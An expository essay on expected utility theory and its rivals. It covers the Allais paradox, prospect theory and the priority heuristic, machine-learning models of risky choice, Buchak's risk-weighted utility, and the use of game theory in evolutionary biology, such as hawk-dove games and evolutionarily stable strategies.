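Philippe Mongin's history, *The Allais Paradox* (2019), argues that Allais offered his example in Paris as a case about the "rational man", not the "real man". Allais thought that a prudent person could have good reasons to prefer A and D, and that the axiom was therefore wrong as a standard of rationality. Economists began treating the example as evidence about behaviour only in the late 1970s. If Mongin is right, repeating the experiment in more countries can't answer Allais's question, because he was asking about people who had thought the matter through.

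In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students Allais's problem, then had them read an argument for the axiom in the style of Savage and an argument against it in the style of Allais, and let them choose again. Most of those who had violated the axiom stuck to their choices. Their violations are hard to dismiss as slips, although reading a respectable defence of their choices may have encouraged the students to keep them.

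Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), found more support for the axioms by working in the opposite order. They first gave subjects an incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. When subjects' choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict and let them revise their choices or give up the axiom. Many subjects wanted to follow the axioms, and many of these changed their choices to fit.

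The two findings are compatible. The independence axiom is attractive as a general rule, but so is a guaranteed million. Which one people give up seems to depend partly on whether they committed to the rule first and whether they have heard the arguments against it. Someone who revises a choice to fit a rule shows that she cares about consistency, but she may not have considered cases like Allais's when she endorsed the rule.

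Researchers have no agreed way to decide which choices are mistakes. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of identifying them in experiments on risky choice. The first is to look for specific misconceptions, the second is to ask people how confident they are in their choices, and the third is to check whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is plainly wrong, as Oprea did with his mirrors. The three methods picked out different choices as mistakes and led to conflicting conclusions about people's real attitudes to risk. An economist who discards people's errors and fits expected utility to the remaining choices will therefore get different utilities depending on the method.

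## Do the rival theories of choice replace expected utility or repair it?

Most theories of choice that economists and psychologists have proposed since Allais keep the basic calculation of expected utility, which assigns each outcome a value, multiplies that value by a weight, and sums the results. Moscati (2023) calls this "multiply-and-add" in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*. The theories differ in where the values and weights come from.

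| Theory | Value of an outcome | Weight of an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | The sum of money | Its probability |
| Expected utility | The utility of the outcome | Its probability |
| Rank-dependent utility | The utility of the outcome | Depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the other outcomes |
| Cumulative prospect theory | The value of a gain or loss | As in rank-dependent utility, but worked out separately for gains and losses |

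### Why the weights depend on rank

For decades, psychologists allowed for people who overrate small chances by replacing each probability p with a weight w(p). But this method can imply, absurdly, that someone would choose a lottery over a sure sum larger than any of its prizes. Suppose she gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19, a typical estimate, and is offered a lottery with ten equally likely prizes of $90, $91 and so on up to $99. The ten weights add up to 1.9, so the lottery scores nearly twice as much as one of its prizes, and she would choose it over a sure $100.

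The economist Jagdish Handa published a theory of this kind in a leading economics journal in 1977. Wakker recounts that the journal received ten comments pointing out the flaw and printed only one. John Quiggin, then a master's student in Australia, had written one of the others. He also found a solution and published it in 1982.

Quiggin's rank-dependent utility applies the function w to the probability of winning *at least* a given amount. In the example, the chance of winning $99 is 10%, so that prize gets a weight of 0.19. The chance of winning at least $98 is 20%, so if w(0.2) is 0.26, the $98 prize gets 0.26 − 0.19 = 0.07. The $90 prize gets 0.29, and each prize in the middle gets less than either the top or bottom prize. The weights add up to 1, so the lottery can't beat a sure $100. A person who follows this theory may give extra weight to the best and worst outcomes, but she never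 prefers a lottery that is plainly worse.

### Prospect theory with numbers

Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory of 1979 had the same flaw as Handa's, and they dealt with it by assuming that people notice and discard plainly inferior options. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they adopted Quiggin's method instead and called the result cumulative prospect theory. This theory differs from rank-dependent utility mainly in treating outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the person's present wealth, and in giving losses more weight than gains of the same size.

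To estimate the values and weights, they asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure sums. The students' median value for a 5% chance of winning $100 was $14, and for a 95% chance it was $78. At the median, they treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance as equivalent to a sure loss of $84. So the students tended to seek risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and to avoid it when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

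Tversky and Kahneman summarised the data with two formulas. The value of a gain x is x^0.88, and the value of a loss of the same size is −2.25 × x^0.88. The weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, w(p) would equal p.

With these estimates, the model reproduces both majority choices in the common-ratio problem, in which most people took a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The formula gives weights of 0.61, 0.26 and 0.29 to probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.25. If we set the value of 3,000 at 1, the value of 4,000 is (4/3)^0.88, or 1.29. In the first problem, the sure 3,000 scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.61 × 1.29 = 0.78. In the second, the chance of 3,000 scores 0.29 and the chance of 4,000 scores 0.26 × 1.29 = 0.34.

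The switch comes entirely from the weights, because 0.61 is a much smaller fraction of 1 than 0.26 is of 0.29. With the same values and the true probabilities, the chance of 4,000 would score higher both times.

Prospect theory also explains why people refuse Rabin's small bet without implying that they would refuse a chance of a billion. Someone with the 1992 parameters turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 because the loss counts for more than the gain. At the same odds, she would risk $100 to win about $274, or $1,000 to win about $2,740. The fit is rough, since the median student in the experiment required $202 to risk $100.

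Allais's original example shows how the theory works and where these estimates fail. Option A pays $1 million for certain, while B has a 1% chance of paying nothing. That 1% has a weight of 1 − w(0.99), or 0.09. In the choice between C and D, the extra 1% raises the chance of winning something from 10% to 11%, and its weight is w(0.11) − w(0.10), or 0.01. The 1% should therefore matter far more to people in the first choice, as Allais expected. But with a value function of x^0.88, $5 million is worth 4.1 times as much as $1 million. A then scores 1 and B scores 1.49, so the model predicts that people will choose B. This weighting function can produce Allais's pattern only if the exponent is below 0.24.

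A simple version of expected utility, with a utility function of the form x^a, has one parameter to estimate. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 model has five: an exponent each for gains and losses, the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25, and a value of the probability-weighting parameter γ each for gains and losses. Its users also have to decide what counts as a gain, because, as Tversky and Kahneman admitted, nobody had a formal theory of how people frame their options. The model describes several patterns of choice that no utility function of wealth can. But parameters fitted to one set of choices may not fit another, and anyone who is free to refit them each time can match almost any result.

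Experimental evidence also casts doubt on rank dependence. If the weight of a prize depends on its rank, moving one prize past another should abruptly change how people trade off the remaining prizes. Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger tested this in 2020 with three-prize lotteries and found almost no change. Quiggin's device keeps the theory from ranking plainly worse lotteries above better ones, but this result is evidence that people don't weight outcomes as he proposed. Wakker and others have disputed the test, and Wakker still regards prospect theory as the leading descriptive theory of choice under risk.

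### The billiard player

Few economists have ever believed that people work out expected utilities in their heads. In 1948 Friedman and Savage compared a person choosing between gambles to an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. The formulas may predict his shots even though nobody thinks he does the calculations. For Friedman and Savage, the test of the theory depends "solely on whether it yields sufficiently accurate predictions" about the decisions in question (quoted in Starmer 2004, *Friedman's Risky Methodology*). Friedman made this a general principle of economics in a 1953 essay, arguing that it is a mistake to judge a theory by the realism of its assumptions.

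The analogy is incomplete because a person who chooses between gambles has no score to show how well she chooses. We know the billiard player is an expert because he wins, so we have reason to expect his shots to match the formulas before we compare the two. The gambler's utilities are inferred from her own choices, so a curve drawn through those choices is bound to fit them fairly well. To justify the as-if defence, an economist should fit the curve to some choices and use it to predict others, as Mosteller and Nogee did with their poker dice. The curve adds something only if it also predicts better than a simpler rule, such as choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff.

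Friedman and Savage had little evidence of this kind. In 1952 they argued that the plausibility of the axioms was indirect evidence that people obey them. Starmer objects that people can accept a principle and still break it, as Savage did when he first saw Allais's example. He allows that markets might bring people's choices into line with the axioms where reflection doesn't. For instance, people usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, but the gap tends to shrink when they take part in repeated auctions. This shows that experience can remove some inconsistencies, but not that people learn to satisfy the independence axiom by taking part in markets.

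Behavioural economists often presented their theories as more realistic than expected utility. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-if behavioral economics*, reply that these economists kept Friedman's as-if method and made the calculation harder. Someone who followed prospect theory literally would have to transform every payoff and every probability before multiplying and adding. They describe the history as a "repair program" in which Bernoulli rescued the average payoff by transforming the payoffs, and prospect theory rescued expected utility by transforming the probabilities. They also complain that behavioural economists usually report a model's fit to old data, which extra parameters can only improve, and seldom test the model on new data.

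The first complaint has less force against theorists who don't claim to describe a mental process. Tversky and Kahneman themselves wrote that people simplify complex problems with shortcuts that are hard to put into a formula. Moscati goes further and argues that all these theories, including the simple rules that Gigerenzer favours, are as-if models because they demand too much of real people's minds. He finds such models acceptable as long as economists admit that they are as-if. The second complaint applies to every theory, whether or not it is meant to describe a mental process.

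In *Risky Curves* (2014), the economists Daniel Friedman, Mark Isaac, Duncan James and Shyam Sunder argued that after decades of work, curves fitted to people's choices still predicted poorly in new settings. In an experiment Isaac and James published in 2000, many people who seemed averse to risk in an auction seemed to like it when they named a selling price for a gamble. If the curve described a person's own attitude to risk, it should not depend on the procedure. The four economists suggested studying the opportunities people face instead. A manager whose company will go bankrupt without a big win may gamble because she has nothing more to lose, whatever the shape of her utility function.

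People do seem to carry some attitude to risk from one setting to another, though much less reliably than economists assume when they apply a curve from a laboratory to a market. Liran Einav and colleagues (2012) studied employees of one large company who chose several kinds of insurance and decided how to invest their pension savings. The risk an employee accepted in one kind of insurance predicted her other insurance choices better than her income or age did. But a single level of risk aversion could account for all the choices of only about 30% of the employees.

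### Rules without multiplication

If people don't multiply utilities by probabilities and add the results, they may follow simple rules instead. This idea is nearly as old as expected utility. Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, claimed in 1738 that his version of the theory matched the practice of sensible merchants. According to Jallais, Pradier and Teira's *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions*, the French philosopher Condorcet disagreed in 1784. He thought that a reasonable merchant uses thresholds rather than an average, asking whether he is nearly certain to avoid ruin and fairly likely to get his money back with a normal profit.

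The best-known modern rule is the priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006. To choose between two gambles with possible gains, you first compare their smallest gains. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, you take the gamble with the higher minimum. If not, you compare the chances of getting the smallest gain, and take the gamble with the lower chance if the difference is at least ten percentage points. If that difference is smaller, you take the gamble with the largest prize.

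This rule has no parameters to fit, and it reproduces the common-ratio effect. It picks a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 at the first step because the minimum gains are 3,000 and zero. In the second problem, both minimums are zero and the chances of getting nothing, 75% and 80%, differ too little to settle the choice, so the rule picks the larger prize. It also predicts the choices of A and D in Allais's example, which prospect theory fails to do with its 1992 estimates. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig also found that people took longer to decide when the rule required more steps.

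Other evidence counts against the heuristic. It picks a sure $60 over a 95% chance of $100, because the minimum gains differ by more than $10. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study valued that gamble at $78, and so would have chosen it over the $60. This failure matters because the heuristic is supposed to work for simple gambles whose average payoffs aren't far apart, as is the case here. In 2008 Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen had people uncover payoffs and probabilities one at a time on a screen. People often looked back and forth between a payoff and its own probability, as if combining the two. Someone using the heuristic would mostly compare one gamble's minimum with the other's.

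A process model such as this is easier to refute than an as-if model, because researchers can test it against data on timing and attention as well as choices. That is a good reason to build more process models. But the priority heuristic shows that a rule can sound more natural than a weighted sum and still describe people's choices less accurately.

### Letting a computer search for the theory

A typical experiment used only a few dozen problems, so researchers could easily invent a theory that fitted them all. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They trained neural networks, flexible mathematical functions that a computer adjusts to fit data, to predict how many people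 would choose each gamble.

An unrestricted network can predict well without telling us anything about why people choose as they do. Peterson and colleagues therefore built a theory into each network and let the computer find the best version of it. One network could choose any utility function but had to multiply the utilities by the true probabilities and add. Another could also choose a weighting function. They tested each on problems it had not seen, and counted how often it predicted the majority's choice:

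| What the network could learn | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|
| A utility function | 81.4% |
| A utility function and a weighting function | 82.3% |
| Any relation between the two gambles and people's choices | 84.8% |
| A mixture of two utility functions and two weighting functions | 84.2% |

Expected utility predicts about four in five majority choices, and all the additional flexibility in the other models adds just over three percentage points. Weighting the probabilities slightly improves predictions for new problems, which partly answers Berg and Gigerenzer's criticism. Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 other well-known theories, and none did better than prospect theory.

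The cumulative version of prospect theory predicted better than the version with separate weights when there was little data, but slightly worse with the full dataset. This agrees with Bernheim and Sprenger's doubts about rank dependence, although the two studies used very different methods.

The largest improvement came from dropping the assumption that people value each gamble on its own. The mixture model has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. It also has two probability weighting functions, one that uses the true probabilities and one that overrates small ones. A further network takes both gambles as input and sets the mix of functions. The model still multiplies utilities by probability weights and adds the results, which makes it look like a repair of expected utility, but a gamble's score now depends on the gamble it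 is compared with. A person's preferences may therefore not even be transitive, and we can no longer measure her utilities in one choice and use them in the next, which was the main thing von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allowed us to do.

In 2024, Tobias Thomas and colleagues questioned how much of this describes people in general. They showed that participants in the large online dataset were oddly close to indifferent between gambles even when one was clearly better, and suspected that many had chosen carelessly. When they added noise to mimic careless choices to a network trained on laboratory data, it predicted the online choices much better. Some of what the 2021 networks learned may therefore come from participants' inattention, much as confusion may explain some of the answers in Oprea's experiments with boxes.

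Other researchers found that theory still helps when data are plentiful. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), Plonsky, Apel and colleagues gave a learning algorithm the elements of an existing psychological theory in which people combine average payoffs with a few imagined outcomes. This hybrid predicted choices better than neural networks trained on the raw gambles, and it also did well in experiments unlike those it had learned from. Its success in those unfamiliar experiments is closer to what the as-if defence requires than any improvement in fit.

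In the same year, Marcel Binz and colleagues took a more radical approach with Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. It predicted the behaviour of new participants better than specialised theories did in almost every experiment, so it passes Friedman's test. But Centaur has billions of parameters and no utility function that an economist could read from them. It can therefore replace expected utility for forecasting choices, but not for explaining them or advising people how to choose.

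### Can it be rational to depart from expected utility?

All these theories are descriptive, and their authors mostly accept that a rational person would maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects this in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her theory has the same form as rank-dependent utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, it gives a score of

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

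where p is the probability of the better outcome. You are sure of getting at least the worse outcome, and r(p) measures how much the chance of improving on it counts for you. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², you are cautious, and an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its full value.

In prospect theory, the weights are usually a sign that people misjudge or misuse probabilities. Buchak's cautious person knows that the chance is one half, but cares more about how badly things could go than about how well. Buchak argues that rationality requires us to take good means to our ends, but that this doesn't settle how to trade a better guaranteed minimum against a chance of something more. In her view, averaging is one reasonable policy among several. Her theory can therefore represent caution about utility itself, which expected utility rules out.

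It also permits Allais's choices. Let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². Option A scores 1. Option B offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of a further gain, so it scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.990. C scores 0.11² = 0.012 and D scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.020. She therefore prefers A to B and D to C without misjudging anything.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs objected in 2015 that such a person can make plans that are certain to leave her worse off. In Savage's example of 100 tickets, she might hold option A and know that, if the winning ticket is between 1 and 11, someone will offer to swap her $1 million for ten chances in eleven of $5 million. She would accept, because the swap would then score (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65. But planning now to swap amounts to choosing B, which she likes less than A, so she would pay $100 today to prevent the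 offer. She ends up with $999,900, when she could have kept her $100, refused the swap and had $1 million whichever ticket won. Someone who maximises expected utility never pays to avoid a choice in this way.

She could save the $100 by resolving to refuse the swap and then refusing it. But she would have to turn down a gamble she would accept if she were facing it for the first time. Her reason would have to be that she might have won with one of the other 89 tickets, though she now knows she didn't. A defender of Buchak can say that a rational person evaluates her plan as a whole and carries it out. Savage holds that tickets that can no longer win should not affect her choice.

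## What did biologists keep when payoffs became offspring?

Savage and Buchak disagree about how a rational person should choose, but biologists have used game theory to explain some of what wasps do, and wasps don't reason about their choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built game theory on top of their theory of utility. In a game, what each player gets depends on the other players' strategies as well as their own. A payoff matrix, the basic tool, shows what each combination of strategies is worth to each player. Biologists kept the matrix but measured the payoffs in offspring instead of utility.

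### Species as players

In 1958, the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher briefly suggested that game theory could explain why some species of butterfly come in several forms. Game theorists already knew that a player can do best with a mixed strategy, which means choosing between actions at random with fixed probabilities, like a card player who bluffs one time in four. Fisher treated the whole species as the player and the share of its members with each form as its mixed strategy, so individual butterflies didn't have to choose anything.

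The geneticist Richard Lewontin worked out a similar idea formally in *Evolution and the theory of games* (1961). His player was a population, its opponent was nature, and its utility was its probability of surviving for one generation. He expected populations to follow the maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case. Suppose one mix of genes gives a population a 95% chance of surviving a wet year and a 45% chance of surviving a dry one, while another gives it 65% and 60%. The second is the maximin strategy, even if wet and dry years are equally common and the first has the higher average. Lewontin therefore dropped expected utility along with preferences. In his account, the surviving populations had acquired their strategies by chance.

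In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), the biologist John Maynard Smith objected that Lewontin had tacitly assumed selection between groups. A trait that protects a population can still disappear if individuals without the trait have more offspring.

Hamilton (1967) had already made individuals the players. He considered insects whose young grow up together in a host, such as a fly pupa, and mate there before the daughters leave. Suppose two females each lay 100 eggs in the same host, and a mother's score is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons fertilise. If half of each brood is male, each mother has 50 daughters and her sons fertilise 50 of the 100 females, so she scores 100. If one mother instead produced only 25 sons, she would have 75 daughters and her sons would fertilise a third of the 125 females, so she would score about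 117. Mothers like her would become more common. Once all mothers produce 25% sons, each scores 150, and none can do better by switching to another proportion. Hamilton called this sex ratio "unbeatable". With n mothers to a host, the unbeatable share of sons is (n − 1)/2n, which approaches one half as n grows.

### Stability instead of rationality

Maynard Smith came to game theory through a manuscript by George Price, an American working in London, on antlers and fighting. He refereed it for the journal *Nature*, which accepted it in 1969 on condition that Price shorten it. Price never sent back a shorter version. Maynard Smith went to Chicago to learn some game theory and then proposed that he and Price write a paper together.

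In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), Maynard Smith and Price asked why animals of the same species so seldom fight to kill. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Arabian oryx have such long, backward-pointing horns that two males must kneel to fight. The usual explanation was that deadly fights would harm the species, but Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know whether restraint could benefit the individual.

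"The Logic of Animal Conflict" simulated 2,000 contests between each pairing of five strategies. Winning added 60 points, serious injury subtracted 100, and a quick finish added up to 20. "Hawk" always fought dangerously. "Mouse" never did, and fled if its opponent attacked. "Retaliator" fought harmlessly unless its opponent escalated. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 and a Mouse 19.5, so Hawks would become less common. In a population of Retaliators, a Hawk averaged −18.1 and a Retaliator 29.0.

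From such comparisons they built a new idea of what it means to solve a game. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare mutant strategy can displace once nearly everyone follows it. Let E(I, J) be the average payoff to an animal that plays I against an opponent that plays J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I),

or E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

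While mutants are rare, nearly all contests are against I, so the first condition usually decides whether a mutant can spread. If the mutant does equally well in those contests, the outcome depends on how each strategy does against the mutant. Maynard Smith and Price named Retaliator as evolutionarily stable, but it narrowly fails to meet this definition. Mouse and Retaliator each score 29.0 against Retaliator and 29.0 against Mouse, so Mouse could slowly become more common by chance.

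Biologists kept game theory's players, strategies and payoff matrix but dropped preferences, deliberation and the rules for working out how rational players would act. Grüne-Yanoff found no evidence that Hamilton, Price or Maynard Smith had read Nash's papers. E(I, J), the expected payoff to strategy I against strategy J, is still a sum of payoffs multiplied by their probabilities, so biologists kept the formula for expected utility without any axioms about preference.

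### Hawks and doves

A simpler game with two strategies has since become the standard example. Two animals compete for a prize worth 4, and an injured animal loses 6. Two hawks fight until one is hurt, so each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 6, an average of −1. When a hawk meets a dove, the dove retreats unharmed and the hawk takes the whole prize. Two doves settle peacefully and get 2 each on average.

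| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

If a share p of the population plays hawk, a hawk averages −p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 5p, and a dove averages 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p. Hawks do better than doves when p is below 2/3 and worse when it is above. At p = 2/3, both average 2/3.

The population can reach this balance if two thirds of the animals always play hawk or if every animal plays hawk in two thirds of its contests. When every animal mixes in this way, any mutant does as well as the rest against the usual mixture, so stability depends on the second condition. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability q, the usual mixture gets a payoff 3(q − 2/3)² higher than the mutant gets against its own kind. This difference is positive for every q other than 2/3, so the mixture is stable.

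The stable population is far from the best one for the group. An all-dove population would earn 2 per contest, three times as much, but it would be unstable because the first hawk to appear in it would earn 4.

### Whose payoffs?

Each payoff in the table stands for a change in the number of offspring an animal can expect. Maynard Smith thought this avoided a major difficulty in applying game theory to people, that of putting money, injury and death on one numerical scale. Fitness, or reproductive success, supplies the scale for animals, because a territory and a wound both affect how many young an animal will have. He called this the main justification for using game theory in biology.

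Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already dealt with the difficulty of putting outcomes as different as £10 and death on one scale. If a person obeys their axioms, her choices between gambles place both outcomes on it. Their theory can't put two people on the same scale, though, and the biologists' model requires payoffs to be comparable between individuals.

In a classical game, each player compares only her own options, so multiplying all of one player's utilities by ten doesn't change her best reply to any strategy. In the hawk–dove model, we compare different animals, because hawks spread only if they have more offspring than doves. If we multiplied the payoffs of the animals that play hawk by ten and left the others alone, the balance would be where 40 − 50p = 2 − 2p, with 79% hawks instead of 67%. This change would be allowed if the payoffs were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, because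 each individual's unit is arbitrary. We can't rescale offspring this way, because a chick counts the same whichever parent hatched it.

Huttegger, Rubin and Zollman (2019), in *Invariance and Symmetry in Evolutionary Dynamics*, showed that how much of this extra structure a model needs depends on the question. In the replicator equation, which they studied, a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Doubling everyone's payoffs makes evolution run twice as fast along the same path, and adding 5 to everyone's payoffs changes nothing. So within one population, a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit is enough to predict where evolution leads, as long as all the individuals share it.

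In a model with two populations, such as buyers and sellers, multiplying the sellers' payoffs by ten makes the sellers adapt ten times as fast while the buyers keep their old pace, so the same starting point may lead to a different outcome. Economists usually treat the payoffs in these models as ordinary utilities, whose units are arbitrary. An economist who finds that most starting points lead to a certain convention may therefore have found a result that depends on the choice of units.

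### Is the model better grounded in biology?

Biologists have two advantages over economists. They can count offspring without watching how an animal behaves in contests, whereas economists infer utilities from the choices they want to explain. Biologists can also justify averaging without the independence axiom. A gene for fighting has many carriers, and as long as their luck is largely unrelated, the gene's spread depends on how they do on average. The insurer with 100,000 policies can rely on averages for the same reason.

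A payoff counted in offspring is well defined, but it still has to be measured. Maynard Smith and Price made up their payoffs, and their result depends on them. They noted that Hawk becomes stable if the chance of injury from each dangerous move rises from 10% to 90%. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that too little was known to put realistic numbers into such models. He withdrew the remark in 1989 because of new results on digger wasps. Even a full count of offspring is a crude measure of how much one particular trait contributed.

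Biologists also cannot assume that animals have found the best available strategy, whereas economists assume that an agent picks the best of all her options. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, observes that natural selection works by small improvements to existing traits, so it can stop at a trait that is better than similar ones but not the best possible.

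Some writers have hoped that evolution would also help economists compare utilities between people, since members of one species should have similar utility functions. *Intraspecific economics*, a 2025 paper, finds this argument unconvincing as it stands because so much of human psychology comes from cultural learning. Fitness does give the model a firmer basis in biology, but only where someone has measured it, since invented offspring counts are no better as evidence than invented utilities.

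### Evolution returns to economics

The political scientist Robert Axelrod brought the biologists' version back to the social sciences in 1980. He ran a tournament between computer programs that repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. He let successful programs become more common in later rounds. Tit for Tat won. It cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod interpreted the scores as numbers of offspring and suggested that Tit for Tat could be evolutionarily stable. Strictly, it has the same weakness as Retaliator, because a program that always cooperates does just as well among Tit for Tat players.

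Many economists ignored or criticised Axelrod's work, but some of them had a problem that evolution might solve. They relied on the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. By the late 1980s it had become clear that players would have to know a great deal about one another's reasoning to reach such an equilibrium.

In 1986 Immanuel Bomze proved that two players who both use an evolutionarily stable strategy are in a Nash equilibrium. He proved the same for any mixture of strategies to which a population returns after a small disturbance. Two rational players with the hawk–dove payoffs, for example, are in equilibrium if each plays hawk with probability 2/3, which is also the stable mixture for animals that don't reason. The economist Ken Binmore concluded that rationality can't be crucial if game theory predicts the behaviour of insects,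 since "insects can hardly be said to think at all". Economists could therefore keep the Nash equilibrium and explain it by evolution instead of reasoning.

Bomze's proofs cover only populations that have settled down, and some never do. Huttegger and colleagues describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.25. The only Nash equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, but under the replicator equation, a population that strays from it moves further away. If a tie is worth −0.25 instead, the population returns. The three outcomes rank in the same order in both versions, so we can't tell from the ranking alone whether evolution leads to the equilibrium.

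The argument also needs something in human society that works like inheritance. Binmore appealed to memes, Dawkins's word for ideas and habits that spread by copying. He argued that people with inconsistent preferences will sometimes be wrong, so their memes will lose out. Grüne-Yanoff complains that economists rarely looked into how such copying happens. This matters because people also copy what is popular or entertaining, which may not benefit them.

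Other economists hoped to use evolutionary models to select between equilibria, since many games have several. By 1997 Larry Samuelson (not the Paul Samuelson who came to accept the independence axiom) was warning that "we must do more than simply borrow techniques from biologists". Evolutionarily stable strategies too often failed to exist in the games that interested economists. He wanted economists to study how people come to change their behaviour.

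In 1986 Robert Sugden had started from a process in which players learn from experience. Their payoffs are utilities, which he distinguished sharply from Darwinian fitness. Each player tries different strategies and compares how well they serve her own ends. A player who often meets hawks learns that playing dove suits her better, and multiplying all her utilities by ten would not change that. Sugden's version therefore doesn't require comparing one person's utilities with another's.

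Sugden used the hawk–dove game to explain conventions such as respect for property. Suppose everyone plays hawk when they arrive first and dove when they arrive second. A latecomer who fights gets −1 instead of 0, and a first arrival who gives way gets 2 instead of 4, so nobody gains by deviating. The opposite rule would be just as stable. Maynard Smith had shown in 1974 that animals could settle contests by such an arbitrary difference, but Sugden's explanation requires only that people learn.

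### Observed animals and imagined people

Grüne-Yanoff concluded that biologists tied their models to observed animals, while economists mostly explored what was possible. Hamilton's work on sex ratios fits this description of biologists well. He listed more than twenty insects and mites that usually mate with their siblings and produce few males, including a mite that typically has one male in a brood of 14. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only species with both features.

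Hamilton's bark beetles are a better test. In species that mate before leaving the place where they grew up, males are scarce, and one sample of 196 beetles contained only 21 males. In other species the males fly to a new tree first, and up to eight females may join each male. Males make up half the young in these species, as Hamilton's theory predicts for insects that mate away from their siblings, and he knew of only one possible exception. If species simply avoided producing more males than they needed, males should be scarce here too.

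The paper by Maynard Smith and Price fits Grüne-Yanoff's account less well. They ran their simulation mainly to find out whether individual selection could explain restraint "even in theory", the kind of exploration he attributes to economists. They took the puzzle from real snakes, deer and oryx, but not the numbers in the simulation. Maynard Smith came closer to a test in 1974, when he predicted that contests of pure display should vary greatly in length and that the eventual loser should not reveal early that it will give up. He found that an earlier study of Siamese fighting fish agreed rather well with both predictions.

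For economics, we can take the theory that people evolved preferences that go against their own reproductive interest. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari used it in 1992 to explain why people care about fairness. Grüne-Yanoff illustrates the reasoning with this game, in which the first number in each cell is Ann's fitness and the second is Bob's:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays top | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |
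| Ann plays bottom | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |

Playing top gives Ann more offspring whatever Bob does, so Bob expects her to play it and plays right, and both get 4 offspring. Now suppose that Ann was born preferring to play bottom, and that Bob can see this. He plays left, and Ann gets 5 offspring, one more than she would get if she preferred whatever gave her more offspring.

The example shows that evolution needn't make utility and fitness agree. But nobody had observed a population in which such a taste spread, or counted its members' offspring. The result also depends on Bob knowing what Ann likes. If he doesn't, he goes on playing right, and her taste for bottom leaves her with 2 instead of 4. To explain fairness this way, an economist would have to find out how well people can read one another's preferences, and how often someone without the preference can fake it.

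## Does natural selection produce expected-utility maximisers?

A gene for fighting spreads according to how well its carriers do on average, but only if each carrier's luck is largely unrelated to the others'. Animals in the same place often share their luck, since a drought or a hard winter affects them all. The average is then a poor guide to which genes will spread, and well-adapted animals may not choose as expected-utility theory describes.

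### Two reasons to play safe

In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, Okasha (2011) imagines an animal that can forage in two ways. One always brings 5 units of food. The other brings 9 units if no predator turns up and 1 unit if the animal has to flee, with an even chance of each. Both bring 5 units on average.

Natural selection may favour the safe option because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last. If the number of offspring were the square root of the units of food, for example, the safe option would yield 2.24 offspring and the risky one an average of 2. This works like risk aversion in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, with a concave curve of offspring against food instead of a concave utility function.

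The other reason applies even if every unit of food produces one more offspring. Suppose animals breed once and then die, and good and bad years are equally common. Animals of a steady type leave 1.9 offspring each, every year. Animals of a variable type leave 3 each in good years and 1 in bad years, an average of 2. Over ten years, five of them good, the variable type multiplies by 3⁵ × 1⁵ = 243, while the steady type multiplies by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613.

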